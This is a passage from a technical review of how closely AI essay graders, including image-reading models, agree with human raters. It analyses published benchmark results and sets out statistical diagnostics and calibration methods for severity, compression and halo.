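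This is not a direct replication. A reviewer that sees another model's scores may stay close to them, and the notes on strengths may have made it more lenient. GPT-4o also had to consider all ten traits at once. Su and colleagues came closer to a direct test in another experiment, where GPT-4o reviewed its own initial scores. They report that QWK was notably lower than when one model scored and a different one reviewed. With different models, the best average over the ten traits was 0.52, so GPT-4o's initial scores seem unlikely to have reached 0.74.

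The test from March 2026 points the same way. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, on EssayJudge essays and their human scores. Their best version averaged 0.516 and scored no higher than 0.624 on any trait. A larger model without this training could do much better, but a lead of more than 0.2 is surprising. Their results table includes GPT-4o-mini's scores from CAFES for comparison but omits GPT-4o's scores from EssayJudge.

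An appendix table in the published EssayJudge paper is captioned "without image inputs", but its values for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are identical to those with images in the main results. Either the caption or the numbers must be wrong. This is a reason to check the main results, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Jiamin Su co-wrote all three papers, so none of them is an independent check on the others. Su and colleagues have released the essays and code, so anyone could repeat the GPT-4o run. Until someone does, the other models' results are a better guide to what to expect. Across the two tests, commercial models other than GPT-4o have 20 kappa values for lexical and grammatical accuracy, and 18 of them lie between 0.46 and 0.66.

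### What the image adds

In EssayJudge, GPT-4o's QWK fell on all ten traits when Su and colleagues removed the image, and GPT-4o-mini's fell on all but lexical diversity. They also tested GPT-3.5, which can't process images, and its QWK ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. This is weak evidence about the effect of images, because GPT-3.5 is also older and weaker in other ways.

Zhang and colleagues make a more detailed comparison. For each trait, they report results for their fine-tuned model when it scores essays from the text alone and from the text and image together.

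| Trait | Text only | Text and image | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay length | 0.363 | 0.472 | +0.109 |
| Lexical accuracy | 0.524 | 0.616 | +0.092 |
| Punctuation accuracy | 0.414 | 0.499 | +0.085 |
| Justifying persuasiveness | 0.342 | 0.416 | +0.074 |
| Coherence | 0.474 | 0.544 | +0.070 |
| Grammatical diversity | 0.559 | 0.602 | +0.043 |
| Grammatical accuracy | 0.541 | 0.580 | +0.039 |
| Argument clarity | 0.249 | 0.242 | −0.007 |
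| Organisational structure | 0.525 | 0.515 | −0.010 |
| Lexical diversity | 0.551 | 0.520 | −0.031 |
| Average | 0.454 | 0.501 | +0.047 |

Including the image improved agreement with human raters on seven traits, six of which have rubrics that don't mention the image. Of the two traits whose rubrics do mention it, justifying persuasiveness improved by 0.074 and argument clarity did not improve. The largest gain was on essay length, even though a chart doesn't show how long an essay is.

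Some of this has harmless explanations. A diagram of a drinks factory, for example, contains the correct technical terms, which may help a model judge whether the student chose and spelled words accurately. It is much harder to explain why a picture would help a model judge punctuation.

Part of the gain may come from how the model was set up. Zhang and colleagues jointly trained the part that reads text alone and the part that reads text and image, with the combined scores as the training target. The text-only figures seem to come from that jointly trained system, so a grader trained from the start to work without images might do better than 0.454. GPT-4o's scores could similarly suffer if the prompt still asks it to judge the essay against a picture that has been removed.

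The way Zhang and colleagues split the essays could also hide some of the image's value. They made five groups by essay, not by question, and tested on each group after training on the other four. A model could therefore train on several human-scored essays about the Australian rainwater system before it scored another one. Even without the diagram, it might learn what a good description of that system contains. The image would probably matter more for a question that wasn't in the training data.

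A useful control would be to give the grader the wrong image, such as the rainwater diagram with an essay about the Underground. If QWK on justifying persuasiveness stayed the same, the grader would not be checking the essay against the image. If it dropped sharply on that trait but barely changed on punctuation, that would be good evidence that the grader reads the image. Removing the image entirely is a weaker test because it also changes the kind of input the model receives.

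All three models did better with the image on average, but a 0.05 gain in average QWK doesn't show that a grader detects when a student has misread a graph.

### Chart types and numbers of images

Su and colleagues also broke the EssayJudge results down by type of image. They highlight coherence in essays about line charts, where GPT-4o had a QWK of 0.89, and say that five other models also did very well. They attribute this to the simple sequence of peaks, troughs and turning points in line charts, which makes the logic of a description easy to follow.

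The evidence that agreement differs by image type is weak. GPT-4o's QWK on coherence was 0.87 across all image types. Only 145 essays describe line charts, and in a sample that size a QWK of 0.89 has a 95% interval of about 0.85 to 0.92, which includes 0.87. For the 62 essays about maps, a true QWK of 0.60 could easily be measured as anything from 0.41 to 0.74. Ten traits and seven image types also give 70 combinations per model, and some of those values will be high by chance.

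GPT-4o agreed better with the human scores when the question had one image than when it had several, on every trait except justifying persuasiveness and grammatical diversity. Five of the eight commercial models generally did better with one image, and the exceptions were Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen-Max. Su and colleagues suggest that several images make the task harder because both student and grader have to combine information from different sources.

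The pattern reversed for justifying persuasiveness, where most of the models tested, both open and commercial, had higher QWK with several images than with one. The researchers suggest that several images give students more data to use as evidence. A simpler possibility is that students' scores vary more on the harder task because some students manage to combine the images and others don't, which alone would raise QWK. Without the standard deviation of the human scores in each group, readers can't tell whether a difference in QWK between one image and several comes from the essays or from the grader's ability to read images.

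In CAFES, Su and colleagues observed that unaided scores tended to be more conservative with several images. Such severity would lower QWK, but it is easier to correct than a failure to understand the images.

### Newer models

The newest models in the three tests are Qwen3-VL-8B, from late 2025, and a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash from April of that year. There appear to be no results for the leading commercial models of 2026 on essays with images, so these figures don't show how well a current grader would do.

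Better models should make fewer mistakes when reading charts and counting words, and GPT-5.5's result on typed GCSE English answers is encouraging. But a newer model isn't necessarily a better grader. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.34 unaided in CAFES, while the older Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 0.41 in EssayJudge. Different prompts may explain the gap, which is another reason to compare old and new models on the same prompt and essays.

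Argument clarity may improve least, because a more capable model would still have to guess how the human raters read an ambiguous rubric.

### Handwritten exam answers

*Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education*, from September 2026, reports the largest recent test of graders that read images. It covers 485 handwritten answers by undergraduates in nine subjects, including machine learning, computer networks and fisheries. The grader receives the question, a reference answer, a rubric and a scan of the student's answer.

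Each question has three to five criteria, which serve as traits. For a question about computer networks, they are identifying the layers, explaining them with a diagram, technical accuracy, examples, and clarity. The course examiner marked each criterion separately, and the maximum mark ranged from 0.5 to 4. The researchers used 72 of the answers, with 291 separate marks, for testing.

Researchers tested three open MLLMs with no examples, with one or three marked examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on 1,483 marks the examiner had given to other answers. Two other faculty members independently marked all 291 test criteria without seeing the examiner's marks.

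| Marker | QWK with the examiner, no examples | With examples | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) | 0.599 | 0.586 | 0.727 |
| InternVL3 (8 billion) | 0.507 | 0.463 | 0.707 |
| Pixtral (12 billion) | 0.483 | 0.432 | 0.659 |
| First faculty marker | 0.564 | – | – |
| Second faculty marker | 0.497 | – | – |

The two faculty markers had a QWK of 0.592 with each other, and the three human pairs averaged 0.551. Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL reached 0.727, more plausibly because it learned how this particular examiner marks than because it marks better than humans. Its training and test marks both came from that examiner, while the two faculty markers had only the rubric and reference answer.

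The fine-tuned model gave exactly the examiner's mark on 61% of the criteria, up from 29% before fine-tuning. The faculty markers matched the examiner on 33% and 24%, and each other on only 20%. People who agree about the quality of an answer can still differ on whether it deserves 2.5 or 2.75, and a model trained on 1,483 marks can learn which fractions an examiner prefers.

A rough calculation leads to the same conclusion. If the three people mark equally accurately and equally severely, their average QWK of 0.551 is also the reliability of a single marker. An error-free grader would then have a QWK of about 0.71 with one marker, or 0.74 if its marks were as spread out as the marker's. The fine-tuned model is at that level. A small model is very unlikely to mark almost perfectly, and much more likely to share some of the examiner's habits, which the other markers would see as errors. If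 the three people differ in severity, an error-free grader's QWK would be higher and this argument is weaker.

The researchers attribute the result to calibration to the examiner. The published figures compare the models only with the examiner, not with the two faculty markers. The fine-tuned model's QWK with the faculty markers should rise if it became a better marker in general, but stay near the examiner's own QWK with them (0.564 and 0.497) if it only copied the examiner.

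The result without fine-tuning is more relevant to someone with no marked answers to train on. Qwen2.5-VL's agreement with the examiner was 0.599, slightly higher than either faculty marker's. The markers' 95% intervals run from 0.46 to 0.66 and from 0.40 to 0.58, so the model did about as well as a colleague and may not have done better. It was lenient by 0.2 marks on average, whereas the commercial models in EssayJudge tended to be strict.

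Examples in the request lowered QWK for all three models. InternVL3 received only one example, and its average mark moved from almost exactly right to more than half a mark too low. With Qwen2.5-VL, 155 of the 291 unaided replies broke the requested format, and the researchers needed a recovery program to extract the marks. Similar tests should count such replies, because leaving out unreadable ones can make a grader look better than it is.

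These QWK values are not comparable with those for essays because they pool criteria with different maximum marks, which can raise QWK just as pooling essay topics does. The human markers' values are pooled in the same way, so the comparison between them and the models is fair. But the results look much weaker question by question. For the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, the values on the 11 test questions range from 0.00 to 0.89 and average 0.45, compared with an average of 0.26 without fine-tuning. Each question contributes only 8 to 45 marks, so the individual values are very uncertain.

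Low QWK on a question didn't always mean large errors. On the fisheries question, the fine-tuned model's QWK was only 0.27, but its average error was about an eighth of a mark. Students had earned 92% of the available marks on average, which left little variation for the model to predict. On the object-oriented programming question, QWK was 0.09 and the average error was 1.6 marks, so the low QWK did reflect large errors. Students' answers to that question included program code, but one question with 20 marks is too little evidence to conclude that code caused the errors.

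The researchers also had each fine-tuned model mark the same answers five times, with some randomness in its output. Marks changed between runs on 50% of the criteria for InternVL3, 58% for Qwen2.5-VL and 64% for Pixtral. A standard measure of consistency over all the marks still looked good, at 0.79 to 0.87, because most changes were small compared with the differences between answers. For any marks that students will see, the researchers recommend making the model always choose its most probable output, which avoids this variation.

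## Finding out why agreement on a trait is low

A QWK of 0.33 on argument clarity means that the grader's scores often differ from the human ones. The QWK alone isn't enough to tell whether the grader is too strict, whether it ranks the essays differently, or whether the human scores are unreliable. Some of these problems are easy to fix, but others have no remedy. A few other statistics can help narrow down the cause, as can reading some of the essays. The statistics work the same way for graders that read images, but most of the research on causes used text-only essays.

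### Two traits with the same QWK

Suppose a grader has a QWK of 0.50 on both grammar and organisation. On each trait, the human scores and the grader's scores both have a standard deviation of 0.8, or a variance of 0.64.

| | Grammar | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's mean minus human mean | −0.8 | 0 |
| Correlation | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| QWK | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| QWK after removing the difference in means | 0.75 | 0.50 |

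The equivalent form of QWK gives 0.50 for both traits: 0.96 / (0.64 + 0.64 + 0.64) for grammar and 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.64) for organisation. Adding 0.8 to every grammar score removes the last 0.64 from the denominator and raises QWK to 0.75. The organisation denominator has no third term to remove, and adding 0.8 to those scores would cut QWK to 0.33. The grader ranks essays fairly well on grammar and poorly on organisation, but this difference can't be seen from QWK alone.

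QWK also does not show the size of the errors here. The average squared error is 0.96 on grammar and 0.64 on organisation, so a student's uncorrected grammar score is likely to be further from the human score than their uncorrected organisation score is.

Rearranging the equivalent form separates the two effects:

$$\text{QWK} = r \times \frac{2 s_h s_g}{s_h^2 + s_g^2 + (m_h - m_g)^2}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation, and the fraction measures how well the means and spreads match. The fraction is 1 when both match exactly and smaller otherwise. It is 0.67 for grammar and 1 for organisation. Shifting or stretching the grader's scores changes only the fraction, so neither can raise QWK above the correlation.

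### A diagnostic procedure

1. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the human scores and of the grader's scores on the trait, and the correlation between them.
2. Compare the means. A lower grader mean indicates severity, and a higher one leniency.
3. Compare the standard deviations. A much smaller one for the grader indicates compression.
4. Compare the correlation with what another human rater achieves against the same reference. If the human does no better, the reference is probably the main problem. If the human does much better, suspect halo or a different reading of the trait.
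5. Group the essays by human score, length, question and image, and calculate the grader's average error in each group.
6. Subtract the average error from every essay's error, then read the essays with the largest remaining gaps in both directions.

Without the subtraction in step 6, the essays with the largest gaps for a severe grader would nearly all be ones it scored too low, so the list would show little beyond the grader's severity. Ideally, whoever reads the essays should not know which score came from the grader.

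When questions include images, step 5 should include the individual question. If a grader scores nearly all 23 essays about the Australian rainwater system too low on justifying persuasiveness, it may have misread the diagram. An average over all 125 questions would hide this pattern.

### Severity

Severity is the easiest cause to find because it shows up directly in the means. In August 2026, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, audited 12 text-only graders from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. The graders scored two sets of essays:

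- 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each essay has five trait scores from 0 to 200, which add up to a total out of 1,000.
- 1,400 English essays from four ASAP questions, each with scores from two trained human raters.

Each grader scored every essay three times, except for one Claude model that became unavailable before it could score the English essays. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting the data. The graders had to reply with only scores, in at most 100 tokens, so the results may not apply to graders that explain their reasoning first.

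On the ENEM essays, the graders' average totals ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it, a spread of 219 points. Their correlations with the human totals all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Five of the 12 show how little one figure reveals about the other:

| Grader | Average total minus human average | Correlation of totals | QWK, average of five traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
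| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation, but their average totals are 149 points apart. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest correlation of all 12 graders, but it ranks behind both Llama models on QWK.

The human ENEM scores come from websites that mark practice essays, and the raters are unidentified, so a grader that scores 40 points lower may not be too strict. The 219-point spread among the graders doesn't depend on the human scores.

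On each ASAP question, the two trained human raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the score range, while those of the most and least severe AI graders differed by 15% to 33%. The extremes of 11 graders will be further apart than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much among the AI graders as among the trained raters.

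Differences in severity explain only part of the disagreement between graders. On the ENEM essays, consistent differences in severity accounted for 17% of the total variance in scores. Another 14% came from graders disagreeing about particular essays, which adding a constant to a grader's scores cannot correct.

A grader's severity also depends on the request. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, the graders' ranking by severity barely changed in Portuguese but changed considerably in English. Asking for one overall score instead of five trait scores on the same essays moved some graders' severity by up to 0.79 of a human standard deviation. The difference in means is therefore informative only when the evaluator measures it with the exact request the grader will receive.

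Many researchers describe AI graders as harsh. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, Kundu and Barbosa (2024) found this of ChatGPT and Llama on ASAP essays. But *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*, in Times Higher Education, describes a test of two ChatGPT versions on 50 undergraduate bioscience essays, where the average AI mark was higher than the human one in all but one case.

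A larger comparison suggests that harshness depends on the model. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open models give 1,000 text-only essays from the ASAP 2.0 collection an overall score from 1 to 6. Twelve of the 18 scored lower than the human raters on average, and the mean difference ranged from −0.49 to +0.28. Two versions of DeepSeek V4 differed by 0.32.

For essays with images, Su and colleagues found in EssayJudge that commercial models usually gave lower scores than the human raters, while open models usually gave higher ones. The commercial models were strict on argument clarity and coherence as well as on language.

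### Harshness on grammar and conventions

The clearest example of models grading particular traits too harshly comes from text-only tests that Kucia and colleagues published in April 2026. On ELLIPSE, even their best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored grammar and conventions more than a point too low on a scale from 1 to 5. The other four models were harsher than Llama on average across the six traits.

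The table gives its results with the keyword prompt. The last column sets the difference in means to zero, as in the earlier estimates.

| Essays | Trait | QWK | Grader's mean minus human mean | Estimated QWK with equal means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE | Cohesion | 0.57 | −0.12 | 0.58 |
| ELLIPSE | Syntax | 0.41 | −0.48 | 0.54 |
| ELLIPSE | Vocabulary | 0.28 | −0.55 | 0.43 |
| ELLIPSE | Phraseology | 0.25 | −0.74 | 0.45 |
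| ELLIPSE | Conventions | 0.22 | −1.05 | 0.52 |
| ELLIPSE | Grammar | 0.20 | −1.04 | 0.49 |
| DREsS | Language | 0.46 | −0.50 | 0.56 |
| DREsS | Organisation | 0.39 | −0.24 | 0.41 |
| DREsS | Content | 0.39 | +0.18 | 0.40 |

On ELLIPSE, QWK ranges from 0.20 to 0.57 across traits, but the estimates with equal means range only from 0.43 to 0.58. Most of the apparent gap between grammar and cohesion therefore comes from differences in severity. For grammar, the estimate is 0.49 and Uto's human-like ceiling on these essays is 0.60, so the model would be moderately worse than one more human rater, though its QWK of 0.20 made it look almost useless.

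The model's errors on grammar also came almost entirely from scoring lower than the human raters. The mean absolute error was 1.06 points, and the mean signed error was −1.04. If the model had often scored too high, those errors would have cancelled some of the low ones, and the signed error would have been closer to zero.

Kucia and colleagues also measured how many essays it takes to detect such a bias. Starting with five essays and adding five at a time, they bootstrapped the average error until its 95% interval excluded zero. For Llama 3.1 70B on grammar and conventions, five essays were enough with both prompts and in both parts of ELLIPSE, so the harshness was stable. Because the method stops at the first interval that excludes zero, the smallest sample sizes are somewhat optimistic. Five essays can show that a grader is harsh, but they give only a rough estimate of how harsh.

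On DREsS, by contrast, the model scored content slightly too high, and detecting the bias took from 95 essays to more than the 6,508 in one part of the set. Correcting the scores by a constant would barely change QWK, since the estimated correlation is only 0.42. Organisation had the same problem in the invented example.

Kucia and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this, that the model focuses on formal correctness while human raters forgive errors that leave the message clear.

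### Compression

A grader's scores can have the same mean as the human scores but be too compressed. In the invented example, suppose the grader's scores for a third trait, vocabulary, have the right mean and a correlation of 0.75 with the human scores, but a standard deviation of 0.31 instead of 0.8. QWK is again 0.50. Adding a constant to the scores would lower it, but stretching them away from their mean until their standard deviation is 0.8 would raise it to 0.75.

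All 18 open models that Rangel and Davalos tested compressed the scale. 97% of their scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. On average, the models gave 4.00 to essays that humans scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that humans scored 1. Kimi K2.6 had an average error of only −0.01 and would have passed a check of the means, but its QWK was 0.49.

Compression of the models' scores lowered QWK less than weak correlation did. The median model's standard deviation was 0.62 of the human one, which would make QWK about 10% lower than the correlation if the means matched. On DREsS content, the estimated loss from compression is about 6%. The median rank correlation was only 0.53.

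A narrow range of scores matters more to individual students than to QWK. A model that gives nearly every essay a 2, 3 or 4 can have a tolerable QWK while scoring almost all the best writers too low, because there are few of them. The median model matched the human score on only 3% of the essays that human raters scored 5 or 6.

*Specialists or Generalists?* (2026) reports a similar problem. Without example essays, its two grading systems gave a 5 to only 7.7% and 11.5% of the essays that human raters had scored 5, and often gave them a 3 or 4. In one of the systems, a problem that a specialist grader flagged in a single aspect, such as mechanics, could cap the overall score. The University of Cambridge describes the same pattern in university marking, where every AI system gave lower marks than humans to essays worth 75 and higher marks to essays worth 50.

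These comparisons group essays by human score, which exaggerates compression when the human scores contain errors. Suppose the human scores average 3 and one rater's reliability is 0.70, as in the earlier example. Essays that the rater scored 5 have an average true score of about 4.4, because the group includes some that the rater overrated. A perfect grader would therefore seem to score these essays about 0.6 points too low, and would seem to score the essays the rater rated lowest too high.

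Two independent human scores allow a fairer check. The evaluator groups the essays by one rater's scores and measures the grader's errors against the other's, whose mistakes are unrelated to the grouping. Sunkavalli did this on four ASAP questions, and the results differed by question:

- On questions 1 and 7, all 11 graders compressed the scale.
- On question 2, there was no clear compression.
- On question 8, which asks for a long narrative, the median grader did the reverse and exaggerated the differences between essays.

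On the ENEM essays, the AI graders scored the weakest fifth 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Sunkavalli treats those figures as upper limits because each essay has only one human score. This compression of scores toward the middle is common, but evaluators shouldn't assume it without checking their own essays.

In EssayJudge, Su and colleagues found that the open models' scores clustered around 3 and 4, with a variance of 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the commercial models. In CAFES, which used a different selection of models, the two groups had nearly equal variances of 0.79 and 0.81. Both papers compare one group of models with another, so neither comparison shows whether the models' scores were more compressed than the human raters' scores.

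### Halo

A grader with halo can still have a respectable QWK. Suppose the human scores for grammar and argument clarity have the same mean and spread and a correlation of 0.60. A grader that copied the human grammar score into the argument clarity column would have a QWK of 0.60 on that trait without judging any arguments.

One simple check is to correlate the grader's scores on each trait with the human scores on every trait. If the grader's argument clarity scores correlate more strongly with the human grammar scores than with the human argument clarity scores, the grader is probably measuring something other than argument clarity.

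A high correlation between the grader's own trait scores is weaker evidence of halo, because good writers tend to do well on several traits. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to remove the effects of each essay's overall quality, each rater's severity and each trait's difficulty, then correlated what was left across traits. A correlation near 0 means there is little halo.

The audit's result on halo is unresolved. In the planned comparison, the graders averaged 0.26 on the ENEM essays, while human raters averaged 0.15 on trait scores from two ASAP questions. That suggested more halo in the graders, but the two groups had scored different essays on different traits. Sunkavalli then had the graders score the same ASAP essays on the same traits as the human raters:

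| Question | Median grader | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP question 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP question 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Now the human raters showed more halo. Their scores had not changed, but their halo values rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 because the new analysis fitted the humans and graders together. Sunkavalli concludes that nobody can compare halo values across studies that used different essays or calculations, and that the question needs a new planned test on matched essays.

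Scoring each trait in a separate request cut median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 in a test of six cheaper models on 125 ENEM essays, and halo fell for five of the six. This is consistent with the small gains in agreement that Huynh and colleagues found with separate requests. Halo is more likely to be a problem in the CAFES results than in EssayJudge's, because CAFES asked for all ten scores at once and EssayJudge used separate requests.

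Lower halo doesn't always raise QWK. The human ENEM scores had a halo value of 0.48, higher than the values for all but one of the graders. A grader that separated the traits properly would lose some agreement with raters who hadn't.

### A different reading of the trait

An AI grader may apply a trait consistently but understand it differently from the human raters. Its scores then correlate poorly with theirs, though their mean and spread may be normal. The main way to find this problem is to read the essays where the AI and human scores differ widely.

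*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, March 2026) tested six models from the GPT and Llama families. The models scored 5,269 text-only essays from two ASAP questions and DREsS, and explained each score. On the ASAP questions, their QWK with a human rater was at most 0.30, compared with 0.72 between the two human raters. On the question where Llama 3's QWK was 0.30, its correlation with the human scores was 0.57, so part of the disagreement came from the mean or spread of its scores.

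Two patterns stood out among the essays with large gaps:

- The models gave higher scores than the human raters to short, underdeveloped essays. These were often readable, and the models' explanations noted that they addressed the question.
- The models gave lower scores to longer, well-developed essays with minor errors. A grammar checker flagged at least one error in every essay with the highest human score, most often in spelling, and the models' explanations dwelt on such errors.

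The second pattern resembles the harshness on grammar in ELLIPSE, but here it lowered the overall score. Mathew and colleagues suggest that human raters tolerate small errors when the argument is good, and add that existing datasets can't be used to test this. To test it directly, researchers could correct the spelling in a set of strong essays, have both people and models score the original and corrected versions, and see whose scores rose more.

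Rangel and Davalos found that human scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with word count, against 0.42 for the median model's scores. That model scored the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 too low. Agreement was best on the questions where human scores depended least on length. Since long essays tend to get high human scores, some of what looks like compression may be the model's weaker response to length.

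A rater who gives a longer essay a higher score may be recognising better development or merely rewarding length, so a model that follows length is not necessarily wrong. In tests by Kucia and colleagues, the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, followed length less closely than the human raters on ASAP 2.0 (a correlation of 0.47 against 0.71) but more closely on ELLIPSE (0.33 against 0.18).

There is a similar disagreement about variety. In CAFES, the image-based test, Su and colleagues argue that models focus on surface errors in grammar and vocabulary and overlook varied language, so they score the diversity traits too low. GPT-4o's notes for its review therefore covered only each essay's strengths. QWK rose most for lexical and grammatical diversity when the review used these notes, and the review lowered QWK when it didn't.

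These results fit the explanation, but they would also fit general leniency in the reviewer, which would raise QWK on any trait where the original scores were too low. Comparing the correlation before and after the review would help tell the two apart, because better recognition of variety should increase it.

By contrast, the University of Cambridge (2026) reports that all the AI systems tested on undergraduate essays gave higher marks for length, vocabulary range and sentence complexity, which often had little to do with academic standards. The human raters in EssayJudge had to reward variety because two of their ten traits measure it, while university examiners mostly had other priorities. The same grader may therefore give variety too much weight compared with one group of raters and too little compared with the other.

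Written explanations can also show which traits a grader emphasizes. Mathew and colleagues counted the praise and criticism of each trait in the models' explanations and trained a separate program to predict the overall score from those counts. On ASAP question 7, criticism of conventions and style mattered most for GPT-3.5, while praise for ideas mattered most for GPT-4.1. Two graders with the same QWK can therefore rely on different parts of the rubric. The counts are indirect evidence, because a model's explanation may not describe how it arrived at the score.

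Low agreement on argument clarity in EssayJudge probably comes from how the model reads the essay or the rubric. In one CAFES example, a student describes a flow chart of ethanol production, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives argument clarity a 1, while the human reference score is 3. Su and colleagues say the model focused on surface errors and overlooked the essay's relevant introduction and logical structure. The rubric's ambiguity could also explain the gap, since a grader looking for a thesis wouldn't find one in a description of ethanol production. If many of the large gaps involve descriptions without a stated argument, rewriting the rubric is more promising than adjusting the scores.

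### Unreliable or bunched human scores

Low agreement isn't always mainly the AI grader's fault. On grammatical diversity in EssayJudge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than the postgraduates (0.60 against 0.56). On organisational structure it did far worse (0.39 against 0.88), so the grader is much more likely to be at fault there.

An AI grader's agreement with a human rater should be compared with a second human's agreement with the same rater on the same essays. On the four ASAP questions in the audit, Sunkavalli found that the best graders had correlations of 0.51 to 0.69 with one trained rater, while a second rater had correlations of 0.62 to 0.77 with the first. On question 8 the best grader's correlation was higher than the second rater's, at 0.69 against 0.62. The ENEM essays have no second human score, so nobody can tell how much of the graders' low correlations there comes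 from noise in the reference scores.

Kucia and colleagues face the same limit because they compared each model with a single reference score per essay. An evaluator with such data can still have two new raters score a random sample of the essays.

If a trait's human scores have a small standard deviation and the grader's errors are no larger than on other traits, its QWK is probably low because the human scores are bunched together. Vocabulary has the smallest human standard deviation of the six ELLIPSE traits, 0.58 against 0.66 to 0.69 for the others, which explains some of its low QWK.

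Running several graders can help find mistakes in the reference scores. Rangel and Davalos found 36 essays, out of 1,000, on which at least two thirds of the open models missed the human score by two points or more. If unrelated models all give an essay a 2 and the reference score is 5, a human should read it again. But models can share a bias. The models scored 24 of these 36 essays too low, and those 24 had a median length of 674 words, about twice the usual length. In the tests by Mathew and colleagues, models from the same family often agreed with each other more than with the human raters. Agreement among graders is therefore only a reason to check the human score.

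## Correcting a grader before use

Corrections range in effort from adding a constant to every score to training a model on thousands of human-scored essays. They address different causes of low agreement, so the cause should be identified first.

| Remedy | What it costs | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the request | A few test runs | Halo, a misread rubric, some severity |
| Adding a constant | 10 to 30 human-scored essays | Severity |
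| Stretching or remapping the scores | About 100 human-scored essays | Severity and compression |
| Review by a second model | Two more requests per essay | Overlooked strengths, possibly only severity |
| Training on human scores | Hundreds or thousands of human-scored essays | A different reading of the trait |

None of these corrections helps when the human scores are the problem. Changes to the request have to come before calibration, because rewording a rubric can change how severely a grader scores and make an earlier correction wrong.

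Averaging several replies from the same model is also cheap, but it does little to improve agreement with human raters. In the August 2026 audit, Sunkavalli found that nine of the 12 graders met a common standard for reliability on a single call. More calls made the scores steadier but no closer to the human scores.

### Three ways to calibrate

Calibration compares the grader's scores with human scores on a small set of anchor essays and uses the difference to correct the grader's scores on all later essays. The anchors should be a random sample of the essays to be scored. For tasks with images, they should cover many different images, or the correction may only reflect how the grader misread one diagram.

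Suppose that on one trait the human scores for the anchors have a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8, while the grader's have a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The grader gives a new essay a 3.

A mean offset corrects severity:

1. Subtract the grader's mean from the human mean, which gives 0.8.
2. Add 0.8 to every score, so the 3 becomes 3.8.

Linear equating also corrects compression, by matching the standard deviation as well as the mean:

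$$\text{corrected score} = m_h + \frac{s_h}{s_g}\,(g - m_g)$$

1. Take the distance of the new score from the grader's mean, which is 0.6.
2. Multiply it by the ratio of the standard deviations, 0.8/0.5, to get 0.96.
3. Add the human mean, so the 3 becomes 4.16.

Equipercentile equating matches ranks, so it can correct a grader that is harsh on strong essays and lenient on weak ones:

1. Find the share of the grader's anchor scores that are at or below the new score. Suppose it is 88%.
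2. Find the human score that stands at the same point in the human ranking. If that is a 4, the 3 becomes a 4.
3. Fill in the gaps between anchor scores by interpolation.

Rounding can undo any of these corrections. If a grader gives whole numbers and the offset is 0.4, rounding the corrected scores to whole numbers returns the original scores. With an offset of 0.6, rounding would raise every score by a full point. It is better to keep the decimals or ask the grader for half points from the start.

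### How much calibration recovered

Sunkavalli tested the three methods on the ENEM essays in 200 trials, each time drawing anchor essays at random, fitting the correction and measuring the error on 400 other essays. The error is the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error size that gives extra weight to large errors, averaged over the graders.

| Correction | Anchor essays | Error in points out of 1,000 |
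|---|---|---|
| None | – | 191 |
| Mean offset | 10 | 167 |
| Mean offset | 30 | 162 |
| Mean offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile equating | 100 | 178 |

Estimating the offset from ten essays gave most of the improvement possible with an offset. The difference between the offset and linear equating is too small to be sure of with 100 anchor essays. According to Sunkavalli, equipercentile equating did poorly because it overfit chance patterns in the anchor sample.

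A rough calculation suggests that the equipercentile result can be explained without overfitting. The human totals had a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the graders' correlations with them averaged about 0.52. If a correction gives the grader's scores the same mean and spread as the human scores, the expected error is 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.52)), or 176 points, which is almost exactly the equipercentile result. Linear equating as defined above should also give 176. The published 154 is what linear regression would give, 180 × √(1 − 0.52²), so the audit's "linear equating" was probably a regression. Regression multiplies the stretch by the correlation, which pulls uncertain scores towards the average.

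On these totals, regression would have the smaller error but a QWK of about 0.43, and its scores would be only about half as spread out as the human ones. Matching the full spread would give a QWK of 0.52 but leave individual students' scores further from the human ones. Someone who reports only QWK would therefore choose the method with the larger error.

By the same arithmetic, giving every ENEM essay the average human score would produce an error of about 180 points. The uncorrected graders had larger errors than that, and the best correction brought the error only 14% below it. Calibration removed the graders' severity but not the disagreements about particular essays, and it left too many errors around a pass mark for unsupervised decisions.

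### How many anchors each trait needs

Ten anchors may be enough to correct a total score but not every trait score. In the tests by Kucia and colleagues, a few essays usually revealed a bias on lower-order traits, while higher-order traits often needed many more. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 70B with the keyword prompt, on text-only essays. The last column estimates how precise an offset from 30 essays would be, based on their published means, spreads and QWKs.

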